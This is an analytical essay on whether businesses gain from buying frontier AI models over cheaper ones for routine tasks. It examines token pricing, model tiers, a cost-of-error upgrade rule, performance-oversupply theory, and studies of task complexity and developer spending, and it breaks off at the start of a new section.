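# Do better frontier AI models matter to most businesses once models are good enough for routine work?

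## How businesses buy and use AI models

A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces text, software code or other output in response to written requests. Businesses use these models to draft letters, write programs, sort documents, answer customers and search records. Training a capable model takes data, computing power and expertise that few organisations have, so nearly every business pays to use another company's model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell most of the leading models and release new ones several times a year. Frontier models are the few most capable ones on sale at a given time.

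### Seats, built-in models and metered access

The most familiar purchase is a seat, which is one employee's subscription to a chat product such as ChatGPT or Claude, or to a coding product such as OpenAI's Codex. Each seat has a fixed fee and a usage allowance. Google charges American consumers $99.99 or $199.99 a month for the two plans that include its most capable model, according to Franzen in *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* (2026), and the more expensive plan has higher limits. A more efficient model lets subscribers do more work within the same allowance, and OpenAI advertised its November 2026 models partly on that basis in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

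A firm can also get a model inside software it already pays for, without choosing the model itself. An accounting package might propose account codes, or a help-desk system might draft replies, using a model the software's vendor chose. Some vendors let users choose the model. GitHub, for instance, added two new OpenAI models to Copilot, its programming assistant, in November 2026, according to らぼまる's *Google DeepMind、Gemini 4 Neonを発表 API提供開始* (2026), a Japanese news item.

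With metered access, the firm's own software sends requests to a model over the internet through an API (application programming interface), and the firm pays for the amount of text sent and received. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, call this by far the most common way for enterprises to adopt language models, though their study covers only this part of the market. One brand name can cover several of these arrangements, so price comparisons can be misleading. For example, "Gemini pricing" may mean the price of the chat subscription, the API or Google's cloud service, and the chat subscription does not include the API (Puter, *Gemini API Pricing*, 2026).

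The company that trains a model may not be the one that runs it for customers. Demirer and colleagues distinguish creators, such as Anthropic, from inference providers, which own or rent the computers that run the models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are all inference providers for Anthropic's models. Developers can also reach inference providers through aggregators. The main one, OpenRouter, is a marketplace that offers hundreds of models through a single connection and charges a fee of about 5%.

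### Tokens and how a bill adds up

AI labs measure use in tokens, the small units into which a model breaks text. A token is about four characters, or three quarters of an English word. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists an average web page at 2,500 tokens and a research paper at 125,000. OpenAI describes the bill as the number of tokens of each kind multiplied by the rate for that kind, then added together.

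Input tokens are what the customer sends, and output tokens are what the model writes. Output costs five times as much as input on every current model listed below from the three laboratories. This is mostly because a model takes in a whole request in a single pass but writes its answer one step at a time, as Demirer and colleagues explain.

Many models also produce reasoning tokens, in which they work through a problem before answering. The customer pays for these too; Google counts them as output. Some models let the customer choose how much reasoning they do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five effort settings, from low to max, and the choice can affect the bill more than the listed price per token does. Simon Willison, a programmer who asks each new model to draw a pelican on a bicycle, recorded the cost of every drawing in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's drawing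 cost 11.55 cents at the high setting and 88.71 cents at max, with the same price per token.

Providers also apply discounts and surcharges. Cached input, which is text the provider has already processed and stored, costs a small fraction of the normal rate. Anthropic charges half price for work that can wait, double for answers up to 2.5 times faster from its top two models, and 10% more for processing that stays in the United States.

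Caching matters most for agents. An agent is a model that works through many steps and uses tools, such as a web browser or a company database, with little human direction. The software around it, called a harness, supplies those tools along with instructions, memory and checks. At each step the agent may need to reread everything it has read so far, so the business is charged for the same text repeatedly. Anthropic gives the example of a one-hour coding session on its second-tier model that uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens. The session costs 58 cents, including 8 cents for running time. If 40,000 of the input tokens come from the cache, the total drops to about 43 cents. Anthropic cut its cached rate by 75% in September 2026, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) interpreted the cut as a sign that a smarter model was no longer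 enough by itself to make a release succeed.

### The models on sale in December 2026

Each laboratory sells its models in tiers, each with its own price and speed. The table gives standard list prices in US dollars per million tokens. Anthropic's prices come from the company's price list. OpenAI's come from its November announcement, as restated in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), except for the price of the small GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI listed in September. Google's come from EconoTimes' *Google Sets Gemini 4 Carbon API Rates at $4 and $20* (2026) for Carbon and TrustList's *Gemini 4 Neon* for Neon.

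| Laboratory | Model | Work the laboratory sells it for | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | Demanding reasoning, long agent runs | $8.00 | $40.00 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | Long-running coding and knowledge work | $4.00 | $20.00 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | A balance of speed and capability | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 5.5 | High-volume sorting and data extraction | $0.10 | $0.50 |
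| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | The hardest projects | $8.00 | $40.00 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | Everyday work | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Luna | Smallest tier | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | The hardest long-running work | $4.00 | $20.00 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | Complex coding, analysis, business workflows | $3.00 | $15.00 |

Haiku costs five times the listed rate once a request passes 100,000 tokens. Carbon was half its current price until an introductory offer ended at the end of November. Google also has a lighter Gemini 4 model, Hydrogen, for fast everyday work.

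Anthropic's price per token falls by a factor of 80 from the top of its range to the bottom, but only by half from Fable to Opus, so the saving from switching to a cheaper model can be modest or enormous. Top-tier prices also differ between companies; for example, Google's most capable model costs the same as Anthropic's second most capable.

Anthropic and OpenAI do not tell most customers to buy their best model. On its November 2026 product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic presents Fable as the choice for ambitious, open-ended technical work and recommends that customers start with Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and knowledge work. It advises developers to run most of their live applications on Sonnet, to give simple jobs to Haiku and to turn to Opus when the reasoning is hardest. OpenAI calls Sol its go-to model for everyday work and, as Newsroom America reported, says that many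 of its employees use Sol by default.

Anthropic's advice to buy its cheaper model, Opus, deserves some weight because it comes from the seller. But Anthropic is paid either way, and customers may spend more on a model they can afford to run all day than on one they ration. The company's own test results are mixed. On AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work, Anthropic reports a slightly higher rating for Opus than for Fable in head-to-head comparisons (1800 against 1785), but a lower score against a marking scheme (61.2% against 66.1%). On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, Fable leads by 51.4% to 42.5%. Opus looks like a sensible place to start, though some firms will have reason to move up from it.

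Open-weight models are the main alternative to all of these. Developers such as Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish these models' parameters (the numbers learned in training), so anyone can download and run them. Many sources call these models "open-source". A firm can run such a model on its own machines or buy metered access from an inference provider, and providers compete hard because they sell the same product. In late 2025, Demirer and colleagues found 14 open models that were each available from at least ten providers. Open models were about 90% cheaper than closed ones with the same measured capability. That figure is a year old, and laboratories have since cut prices on their smaller models, so the gap may have narrowed.

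### Three routine tasks

From here on, "routine task" means business work that comes up often, that someone can specify well, and whose result someone can check against a standard.

To code a supplier invoice, a clerk or a model assigns each line to an account, a cost centre and a tax treatment. There are thousands of invoices, the rules are written down, and an accountant can compare the result with the ledger.

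The standard for answering customer-support questions is looser. The reply must be consistent with company policy and the customer's record, and it must resolve the customer's question. Customers usually complain about wrong answers, but not always, and they have to wait while the model works.

Reviewing contracts is the least routine of these tasks. The reviewer compares a supplier's draft with the firm's list of acceptable terms and flags any differences. A lawyer can check the work against the list, but this takes time, and a missed clause may not be noticed until a dispute years later.

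List prices matter much more for some of these jobs than for others. If an invoice and its coding rules take 2,500 input tokens and the answer takes 200 output tokens, processing 100,000 invoices costs $35 on Haiku 5.5 and $2,800 on Fable 5.2. If reviewing a contract takes 25,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, one review costs about a third of a cent on Haiku and 28 cents on Fable, both negligible next to a lawyer's fee. These rough figures leave out the cost of reasoning tokens, repeated attempts and, above all, the people who check the results.

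### What a capability score measures

Buyers often compare models using the Intelligence Index, a composite score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The 2025 version that Demirer and colleagues used combined eight benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems in areas such as science, mathematics and programming. On that version, GPT-3.5 Turbo, the top model at the end of 2022, scored 8 out of 100, and its successor, GPT-4, scored 24. Laboratories also cite the index to promote their models. Google's announcement of Neon, as quoted by らぼまる, listed a score of 61 and third place overall.

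A single score is a reasonable summary because models that do well on one of the component tests tend to do well on the others. But Demirer and colleagues warn that a rise from 20 to 21 may represent a different gain in difficulty or usefulness than a rise from 60 to 61. For a firm that codes invoices, the useful gains may all have come years ago, when models first began to read scanned bills reliably, and every gain since may be worth almost nothing. For contract review, the value might stay flat for a long time, then jump once a model can work with a full agreement and its annexes at once. The index doesn't capture these differences. It also has the usual weaknesses of benchmarks, such as test questions that have leaked into a model's training material.

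It can also miss a difference that some buyers would notice. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, it scored 61, the same as OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI charged two and a half times as much per token for Astra. Willison noted that Astra was better with very long documents. Astra had a perfect score on OpenAI's own test of finding eight items planted in a text of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens. A legal department with long agreements might pay for that, but an accounts office would have no use for it.

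The question is whether a business that already has models good enough for work like this gains anything worth paying for when a laboratory releases a better one. If only some businesses do, it is useful to know how they differ from the rest.

Many of those who supply evidence on this question have a financial interest in the answer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google need customers to want the next model, at least to recover the cost of training it, though they also profit from their cheaper models. Inference providers that host open-weight models gain when customers decide they don't need frontier models, and OpenRouter earns a percentage when customers divide their spending among several models. Consultancies sell advice on which models to use, and investors hold shares in both frontier developers and companies that offer alternatives. The academic work also has commercial ties. *The Emerging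 Market for Intelligence* has four authors, three of whom listed Microsoft or Amazon as an employer, and both companies sell access to models of every grade.

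## The argument that extra capability stops paying

Sceptics often say that frontier AI has reached "diminishing returns". Some mean that the models are improving more slowly, and others mean that each improvement is worth less to an ordinary buyer. Either claim could be true without the other, but only the second bears on whether a business should pay for the newest model.

### Two meanings of diminishing returns

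Talk of slower progress spread in November 2024, when The Information, Bloomberg and Reuters reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were getting less than they had hoped from training ever larger models. Reuters blamed a shortage of human-written text, rising costs and trouble with energy supply, according to Tech Brew's *Top AI models may have hit a wall*. Such talk returned in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and critics found it only slightly better than earlier models. Cal Newport explained the disappointment in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* by arguing that laboratories had stopped gaining much from pretraining, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text, and had turned to refining existing models for particular kinds of task.

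Progress since then has made this claim out of date. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted trend lines to four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration on three. The acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which have improved two to three times as fast as other models. On Epoch AI's composite index, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 was at 174 on Globaia's chart of the index. Epoch recalculates the whole index as it adds models, so scores taken in different months can differ by a few points.

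None of this refutes the claim about value. The three measures that accelerated lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and laboratories can use those checks to train models. Epoch AI warns that work without such checks may not have sped up in the same way, so an accounts department may have noticed little improvement. Fast progress also fits with doubts about the value of upgrades, because the faster capability grows, the sooner it exceeds what a particular job needs.

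Commentators often confuse the claim that AI progress is slowing with the claim that further progress would add little value for businesses. In the Tech Brew article about a slowdown, Chandrasekaran of the advisory firm Gartner said that existing models were already "far beyond the use cases" that companies deploy. That would matter just as much if progress were speeding up. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, told Newport that he heard few companies call the models of 2025 much more useful than those of 2024, even though the newer ones did better on benchmarks. This remark is also about value, and it is more interesting than the prediction of a plateau that accompanied it.

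### Four premises

To conclude that a typical firm gains little from each new top model, one needs four premises:

1. Most business tasks have a quality ceiling, beyond which a better result is worth nothing extra.
2. Current mid-tier models already reach that ceiling.
3. A top model costs more, or takes longer to answer.
4. The work that firms want done stays roughly the same.

If all four hold, a firm that upgrades pays more for the same result. They can fail separately, and the consequences differ.

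Invoice coding has a ceiling because once a line has the right account code, no model can improve on it. A more persuasive sales proposal, however, may win more business, and there is no obvious point at which more persuasion stops helping. For work without a ceiling, a better model can always add something, so the firm has to decide whether the improvement is worth the price.

If instead the ceiling exists but mid-tier models fall short of it, the argument is premature, and the firm should keep upgrading until an affordable model reaches it. A business can test whether mid-tier models reach the ceiling on its own records, for instance by running last year's invoices through two models and comparing both results with the ledger.

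The argument depends on the best model being more expensive or slower than the others, since otherwise a business would have no reason to refuse even a small improvement. At any given date, the best models generally do cost more, as the laboratories' price lists show. But any particular level of capability becomes cheaper over time while the newest capabilities stay expensive, a pattern that Watkins (2026) calls "model-year" pricing in *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up*. A firm that never buys a frontier model may therefore still use last year's frontier capability at a lower price. The good-enough argument gives such a firm a reason to wait, but it doesn't show that frontier progress is irrelevant to it.

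The premise that firms' work stays the same is the hardest to test, because a study of the tasks firms do today can't show which tasks they would take on if a model could do them. If better models lead firms to attempt new work, calculations based on current work will understate the value of an upgrade.

### When an upgrade pays

A little arithmetic makes "good enough" more precise. Suppose that a task is worth *v* dollars when it goes right and causes a loss of *L* dollars when it goes wrong. The model gets it right with probability *p*, and each attempt costs *c*. On average, the task is then worth

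*p* × *v* − (1 − *p*) × *L* − *c*, which equals *p* × (*v* + *L*) − *L* − *c*.

Switching to a better model changes *p* and *c* and leaves the rest alone. So an upgrade pays when

(rise in *p*) × (*v* + *L*) > rise in *c*.

The rule counts the loss as well as the value because each extra success earns *v* and avoids *L*. The table below applies the rule to two tasks, with values and losses invented for illustration. The extra cost is the difference in list price between Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 for the invoice and the contract described earlier, excluding reasoning tokens.

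| | Coding one invoice | Reviewing one contract |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a good result (*v*) | $1 | $200 |
| Loss from a bad result (*L*) | $5 | $2,000 |
| Worth of one extra percentage point of success | 6 cents | $22 |
| Extra cost of the top model | 2.8 cents | 28 cents |
| Improvement needed to cover that cost | 0.46 percentage points | 0.013 percentage points |

The bottom row also gives each task's good-enough threshold, the success rate above which a better model adds more cost than value. If Haiku already codes more than about 99.5% of the invoices correctly, Fable would not be worth its price even if it never made a mistake. For the contracts, the threshold is about 99.99%. A model that succeeds 99.7% of the time would therefore be good enough for the invoices but not for the contracts.

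These thresholds are higher than one might guess, because running a model costs little compared with a mistake. They are also sensitive to the assumptions. If an automatic check caught most coding errors early and cut the average loss to 50 cents, Fable would need to improve on Haiku by about 1.8 percentage points. The required improvement would rise by a similar amount if Fable wrote 2,000 reasoning tokens for each invoice and Haiku wrote none.

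The word "most" is also ambiguous under this rule, because it can refer to tasks or to businesses. Suppose a firm handles 100,000 invoices and 200 contracts a year, and a top model is one percentage point better at both. After the extra cost, upgrading gains the firm about $3,200 on the invoices and $4,300 on the contracts. The invoices are routine and make up well over 99% of its tasks, but the contracts provide more than half the benefit. So even if most business tasks don't need a frontier model, it doesn't follow that most businesses have little use for one.

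Zellinger and Thomson (2025) give a fuller version of this calculation in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*. They define the "price of error" as the most a firm would pay to avoid one mistake, which corresponds to *v* + *L* above. They add prices for each second of waiting and for each time the model declines to answer and passes the question on, perhaps to a human expert. The best model for a given use has the lowest expected total cost.

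The paper compares six models, three with reasoning and three without, on 500 of the hardest questions in MATH, a standard set of mathematics problems. The reasoning models made far fewer errors, but cost 10 to 100 times as much per question and took up to ten times as long. If waiting cost nothing, they were still the better value once a mistake cost more than 20 cents, according to the detailed results, though the figure in the abstract is one cent. Even 20 cents is a low threshold, since redoing a five-minute task uses 20 cents' worth of time at a wage of only $2.40 an hour. When waiting cost up to $5 a minute, the reasoning models were generally the better value once a mistake cost more than $10.

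Zellinger and Thomson conclude that firms automating meaningful human work should usually buy the most powerful model available. Their experiment supports this for work on which cheap models often fail. On a routine task, however, the success rates of cheap and powerful models may differ by only a fraction of a percentage point, so mistakes must be much more expensive to justify the powerful model. At the invoice costs in the table, an improvement of 0.1 percentage points would justify the upgrade only if a mistake cost more than about $28. The study also used models from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and both cheap and powerful models have since improved.

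The price of error is hard to estimate, and firms may get it badly wrong. For medical diagnosis, Zellinger and Thomson multiply an average malpractice payout of about $500,000 by the chance that a diagnostic error leads to a lawsuit, which gives $333 per error. This estimate leaves out the harm to patients who never sue. A hospital that included it would get a much larger number and might choose a different model.

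### Who makes the argument

In July 2025 *The rise of good enough LLMs*, by the technology advisory firm Constellation Research, asked whether anyone would care that a new model was 0.06% better at mathematics or reasoning than a cheap one intended for a call centre. The firm expected upgrades to bring little improvement in documentation, summarising, extracting information or drafting content. It thought the value would come from customising models and from orchestration software, which combines several models. Its evidence came mainly from suppliers. The software company Zoho had built its own models into its products, initially at no extra charge, and Amazon counted 10,000 customers for its Nova models, which get little press coverage.

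Those examples show that vendors saw a market for adequate models. Constellation gave no measurements of how well such models did the work, and the number it chose makes the argument look stronger than it is. With the invented figures above, an extra 0.06 percentage points of success is worth about a third of a cent on an invoice, far less than the difference in price, but $1.32 on a contract, nearly five times the difference. Constellation also suggested that the laboratories had "hit the wall". This repeats the claim about slower progress, which now looks wrong, but the forecast about summaries and call centres doesn't depend on that claim.

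*When will language models be good enough?*, by the machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel (2026), asks whether language models, whose training costs are rising about fivefold a year, will develop as airliners did. In the 1960s Boeing treated the 747 as a lesser project than its planned supersonic airliner. Sixty years later most airliners still resemble the 747, because halving the time of an Atlantic crossing was not worth the expense and noise. Raffel doubts that a request for a taco recipe needs a model that can solve Paul Erdős's open mathematical problems. He also cites Simon Willison, who asked Fable to fix a small display bug. The model built its own testing framework and took screenshots before changing two lines of code. Raffel suspects that a weaker model with suitable tools would have handled the job better, and recommends more work on shrinking models that are already good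 enough.

The taco recipe is an example of a quality ceiling. The aeroplane example is about cost, since many passengers would have liked to arrive sooner but faster flights were too expensive. Businesses pay for tokens, not directly for training, so the parallel holds only if laboratories raise their prices to recover training costs. The bug story is also about cost, because Fable did fix the bug. Raffel's most useful evidence for a buyer is probably on small models. According to reports he cites, open-weight models that run on modest consumer hardware are now nearly as useful as late-2025 frontier models as coding agents, provided they have a good harness.

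In *Are Frontier Models Becoming A Commodity?*, Josh Bersin, an analyst of human-resources technology, compares language models with the relational databases of the 1990s. Oracle, Sybase, Informix and others competed on elaborate features until customers found that it hardly mattered which database they used and focused on the applications built on top. Bersin expects the same to happen with AI, and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has made a similar argument. In Bersin's research on more than 200 companies, only about 8% were building substantial AI applications of their own. Many others gave employees access to AI and hoped for good results.

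The 8% figure suggests that most companies have more pressing problems than their choice of model, but it doesn't measure what a better model would be worth to the companies that have built something. The database comparison is also weaker than it looks. Databases have reached a ceiling on correctness, since any two sound ones that hold the same records return the same rows for the same query, but two language models can read the same contract and disagree about whether a clause is acceptable. Bersin also has an interest in the view that applications matter more than models, because he sells Galileo, an AI system that uses Claude but can run on most models. Like Constellation, he says that model improvement is slowing, which Epoch AI's measurements contradict.

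Some buyers seem to have reached a similar position without any theory. The Next Web (2026), relaying a CNBC report, described companies choosing the cheapest model that meets their quality standard because their bills run into millions of dollars a month. This is an informal use of the upgrade rule, and it works as long as the company sets the standard for each task based on what mistakes would cost.

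### Performance oversupply

The theory behind these arguments is older than language models. In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), Clayton Christensen used the term "performance oversupply" for cases where suppliers improve a product faster than customers can use the improvements. His main evidence came from unusually detailed records on computer disk drives.

By 1988 the average 5.25-inch drive held almost 300% more than mainstream desktop computers required, and the smaller 3.5-inch drive had just reached the required capacity. With two adequate products to choose from, many computer makers switched to the smaller drive because it let them build a smaller computer, even though its storage cost 20% more per megabyte. The 3.5-inch drive's share of desktop sales rose from under 1% in 1985 to 60% in 1989.

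Buyers then almost stopped paying extra for smaller drives as well. Christensen estimated statistically that in 1986 they paid an extra $4.72 for each cubic inch of reduction in a drive's size. By 1989, after they had redesigned their machines around the small drives, they paid 6 cents. Manufacturers then competed on reliability, but once drives could run for nearly a million hours between failures, buyers stopped paying extra for that too, which left price as the basis for competition. Christensen found the same order in other markets, where customers choose first by what a product can do, then by reliability, then by convenience and finally by price.

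A feature is oversupplied if buyers have stopped paying more for further improvement in it. The theory doesn't simply favour the cheapest product; the desktop makers paid extra for the drive with less capacity because it was better in another respect.

Gautam Mukunda (2026), whom Christensen mentored, applied the theory to AI in a Bloomberg column. He argues that frontier laboratories build their costs around their most demanding users, while cheaper rivals can offer last year's capability to everyone else. Followers in AI are months behind, rather than years behind as they were in disk drives. In response to the objection that intelligence may have no useful limit, Mukunda says it is enough for the theory that models improve faster than some customers' needs, and that those customers make up most of the market.

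That reply is logically sound, but his evidence for it is thin. His leading example is the protest over GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that some users preferred to GPT-5 for its warmth. About 800,000 people, or 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, were still choosing it each day when OpenAI retired it. They were mostly attached to its manner, which matters little to a firm choosing software to process invoices. Mukunda's larger conclusion, that the laboratories may never profit from what they have built, is also separate from whether businesses need better models. A customer who switches to a less capable model may even stay with the same laboratory.

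The disk-drive comparison is also strained because capacity and reliability were separate features of a drive, and extra megabytes didn't prevent breakdowns. Capability and reliability are harder to separate in language models, because a more capable model is often more useful precisely because it makes fewer mistakes on work the old one could already do. If every model on sale could code an invoice, buyers in Christensen's sequence would begin to choose on reliability, and the frontier model might be the most reliable.

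There is also some doubt about how common oversupply is. *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, published in *MIT Sloan Management Review*, tested the theory on 77 cases that Christensen and his co-author Michael Raynor had put forward, consulting one or more experts on each. In 60 cases (78%), the experts did not think that the established companies had exceeded, or were likely to exceed, what customers needed. They considered such oversupply infrequent even in computing. Only seven cases fitted all four of the theory's main elements. These are individual judgements, some perhaps mistaken, and they don't refute the capacity figures for disk drives. But Christensen and Raynor chose the cases to illustrate the theory, so oversupply is probably more common among them than among products in general.

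Customers sometimes find new uses for extra capability, so the premise that work stays the same doesn't always hold. Office computer networks quickly became faster, for example, and customers kept finding ways to use the added speed. The evidence from personal computers is mixed. Christensen and Raynor recalled that typists in 1983 had to pause while the processor caught up, whereas later processors were faster than most customers could use. That is right for typing, because once the processor keeps up, a faster one doesn't help people type faster. But Apple used a powerful processor in its 1984 Macintosh to run a graphical interface, which made the computer easier for beginners.

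Mukunda's own use of AI looks more like the network than the typewriter. He describes giving Claude tasks that would have been unthinkable a year earlier and using ten times as many tokens. The technology analyst Azeem Azhar argues more generally that cheap AI creates demand for better AI. This seems most plausible for open-ended work such as research or planning, where someone with a better tool can ask harder questions. An accounts office has less room to do so, because a more capable model won't increase the number of invoices its suppliers send.

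## How much business work needs a top model

The argument's first two premises are that most business tasks have a quality ceiling and that mid-tier models already reach it. Researchers have tested these premises by rating task descriptions, asking experienced workers to grade what models produce, and studying which models businesses pay for. Estimates of frontier models' share of the work range from under a tenth of tasks to nearly half of tokens, partly because tasks and tokens are such different measures.

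### Rating tasks by complexity

The lowest estimate comes from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School and the consultancy Accenture, which published a framework in November 2026 for working out what AI agents cost a large organisation. The framework covers more than 18,000 tasks and work activities in 923 occupations, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton-Accenture Agentic Cost Framework (WAcX)* (2026). The descriptions come from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations.

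In *Most work doesn’t need the Ferrari of AI*, Gerut (2026) reports that the researchers first considered how much physical activity and human contact each task involves, and kept the 11,339 tasks that an agent could take on. They then scored each one on five measures of complexity: how many steps depend on one another, how many computer systems are involved, how much data is required, whether any of it is sensitive, and whether the work is subject to laws, regulations or audits.

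They rated more than 90% of these tasks as routine enough for cheaper models. In each of the 19 industries they studied, 6% to 11% of the work that agents could do would typically need a frontier model. In life sciences, for example, they rated developing a quality-control system for production and drafting a patent application as complex, but rated enrolling people in programmes and drafting copy as low in complexity.

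Under the framework, a health care company with 100,000 employees and 35 AI agents would spend about $155 million over five years, or roughly $310 per employee per year. An insurer of the same size with as many agents would spend about $520 million, or roughly $1,040 per employee per year. Computing is among the largest costs in most of the industry estimates and a main reason they differ so much, so the choice of model could change the total considerably.

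The researchers scored the complexity of tasks but did not test which models could do them. Some of their measures, such as the number of interdependent steps, plausibly predict whether a weaker model would fail. Others relate more to the setting. Payroll work uses sensitive data and has to satisfy auditors, but a small model might do it well, and a firm worried about the data might prefer an open-weight model on its own machines to any frontier model. James Crowley of Accenture, a co-author, defends the broad definition, arguing that regulations and the number of systems also make a task complex. That is reasonable for estimating the cost of an agent, but less so for deciding how capable its model must be.

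The scoring could also underrate some tasks. Drafting copy scored low, presumably because it has few steps and involves few systems, but copy, like a sales proposal, has no obvious limit to its quality. So although 6% to 11% could overstate how much work cheaper models can't do, it could understate how much work a better model would improve.

As with the invoices and contracts, a small share of the tasks can account for a large share of the value. If 8% of a firm's tasks are complex and each is worth 11.5 times as much as a routine one, they account for half the total value. That ratio seems plausible for a patent application compared with an enrolment form. Co-author Eric Bradlow of Wharton mentions drug research, where finding a promising mix of molecules could bring in billions, and his co-author Crowley calls frontier models essential for specialised, high-stakes work. The researchers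 also found that in capital markets, technology and aerospace, companies' highest-volume tasks tend to be the more complex ones.

Accenture sells AI deployment, and clients have more reason to hire it if different tasks need different models. It advertises its skill at matching models to tasks. One of its internal platforms processes about 8.7 trillion tokens a week and sends each task to a suitable model, at about a sixth of what a frontier model would cost. This commercial interest is a reason to test the estimate with real models, though it doesn't make the estimate wrong.

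### Grading what models produce

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) provide one in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They too started from O*NET, and used GPT-4 to select tasks where a language model might cut a worker's time by at least 10%. They collected 12,078 realistic examples of 6,648 tasks and gave each example to five of 41 models. People with experience of the job graded the answers from 1 to 9 by how they thought a manager would judge them. A 7 meant the answer was just good enough to use without edits, an 8 that it matched an average worker's, and a 9 that it was better.

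Across more than 60,000 grades, 60% of answers were usable without edits. About 50% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. The results for office work varied by job family:

| Job family | Answers usable without edits | Average time a person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours |
| Business and financial operations | 55.6% | 13.7 hours |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 hours |
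| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours |
| Sales | 62.6% | 4.8 hours |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours |

These averages include some old and weak models. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Success rates rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year, so frontier models may be near 80% by now if the trend has continued. The best models of 2025 reached 80% only on tasks that take a person five minutes or less.

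That is far from the invoice example, where a small model was good enough only above about 99.5%. The comparison is a little unfair, because coding an invoice is much narrower than a three-hour administrative task, and a firm can give its model detailed rules and automatic checks. The test was also unrealistic in ways that probably partly offset each other. The prompt contained everything the model needed to know, which is rare in real work, but the model couldn't open files, use software or write more than 700 words. Still, the claim that mid-tier models already do most office work well enough looks premature if nobody checks the results. It is easier to believe for first drafts, which employees will edit anyway.

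More than half of the usable answers fell short of the top grade, so the graders often thought a better answer was possible even when the existing one was good enough to use. The study didn't measure whether a manager would pay for the improvement. A manager may well not pay for a better internal memo.

Mertens and colleagues also separated the effect of a model's size from that of its release date. Models with over 100 billion parameters did better than smaller ones on short tasks but only modestly better on long ones. Newer frontier models did better than older ones by about the same amount on tasks of every length. A firm with long tasks might therefore gain more by replacing a two-year-old model with a new one than by moving to the biggest model of the same age. But the 100-billion-parameter cutoff doesn't match the laboratories' price tiers, so a firm can't use the result to choose between,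 say, Fable and Opus.

The study also found that success rates were only about 6.6 percentage points lower on tasks that took a person ten times as long, and in about half of the job families length made no statistically significant difference. If long tasks usually have more steps that depend on each other, counting steps may not be a good way to find the tasks that need a top model. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work by the evaluation organisation METR, mainly on software tasks, found a much steeper decline. One possible reason is that many programming tasks have a single correct result, while a report or a lesson plan can be acceptable in many forms.

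### What developers buy

Neither study shows how businesses spend their own money. The most detailed source on this is work by Demirer and colleagues, who combined usage records from OpenRouter and Microsoft Azure with Intelligence Index scores.

The OpenRouter data come from its public web pages and from copies in the Internet Archive. The pages list how many tokens each model processed each day, with complete figures from January 2025. OpenRouter also takes a random sample of requests and sorts them into twelve uses, such as programming, legal work and translation. The Azure data cover individual firms from July 2023 to June 2025.

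OpenRouter's customers aren't typical businesses. Most are developers building applications, many of them at start-ups. Programming made up nearly half of the tokens in late 2025, and role-play, in which people chat with fictional characters, made up about 15%. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) puts OpenRouter's share of the market for running language models at just under 1%. Azure probably has more established companies as customers, but its records cover only selected customers and a limited range of models, mainly OpenAI's. The version of the paper that the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* published in 2026 relies on OpenRouter.

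Demirer and colleagues measured the capability that customers buy by giving each token the Artificial Analysis index score of the model that processed it, which they could do for 87% of OpenRouter's tokens. In December 2025 the median token came from a model that scored 44 out of 100. The 90th percentile was about 60, while the best model available scored more than 70. (Artificial Analysis has since revised the index, so these scores aren't comparable with those of late 2026.) Firms in the Azure data also didn't concentrate their use on frontier models.

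Programming had the highest average at 51, followed by science at 47, while trivia averaged 37 and translation 32. Even programming averaged about 20 points below the frontier. Part of that gap may reflect marketing. In August 2025 xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a fast and cheap programming model, and some coding applications offered it free. It gained a large share of use within a week.

Customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation (getting web pages to rank well in search results), compared with 17 cents for translation and 16 cents for legal work. Demirer and colleagues describe search optimisation as a high-stakes use in which customers will pay for extra capability. That explanation seems odd, because it implies that more depends on a web page's ranking than on a contract.

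The 16-cent figure may be low because law firms that worry about mistakes buy specialised legal software or deal directly with a laboratory, and so never appear on OpenRouter. The legal requests that do appear may come from a few applications that process documents in bulk. Those requests don't necessarily go to poor models, since Demirer and colleagues found that legal users, like programmers, were quick to adopt new ones, and a recent model can be both cheap and capable. The figure is weak evidence that legal work doesn't need a good model, because the price of a token can be a misleading measure of what is at stake.

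### Staying behind the frontier, but following it

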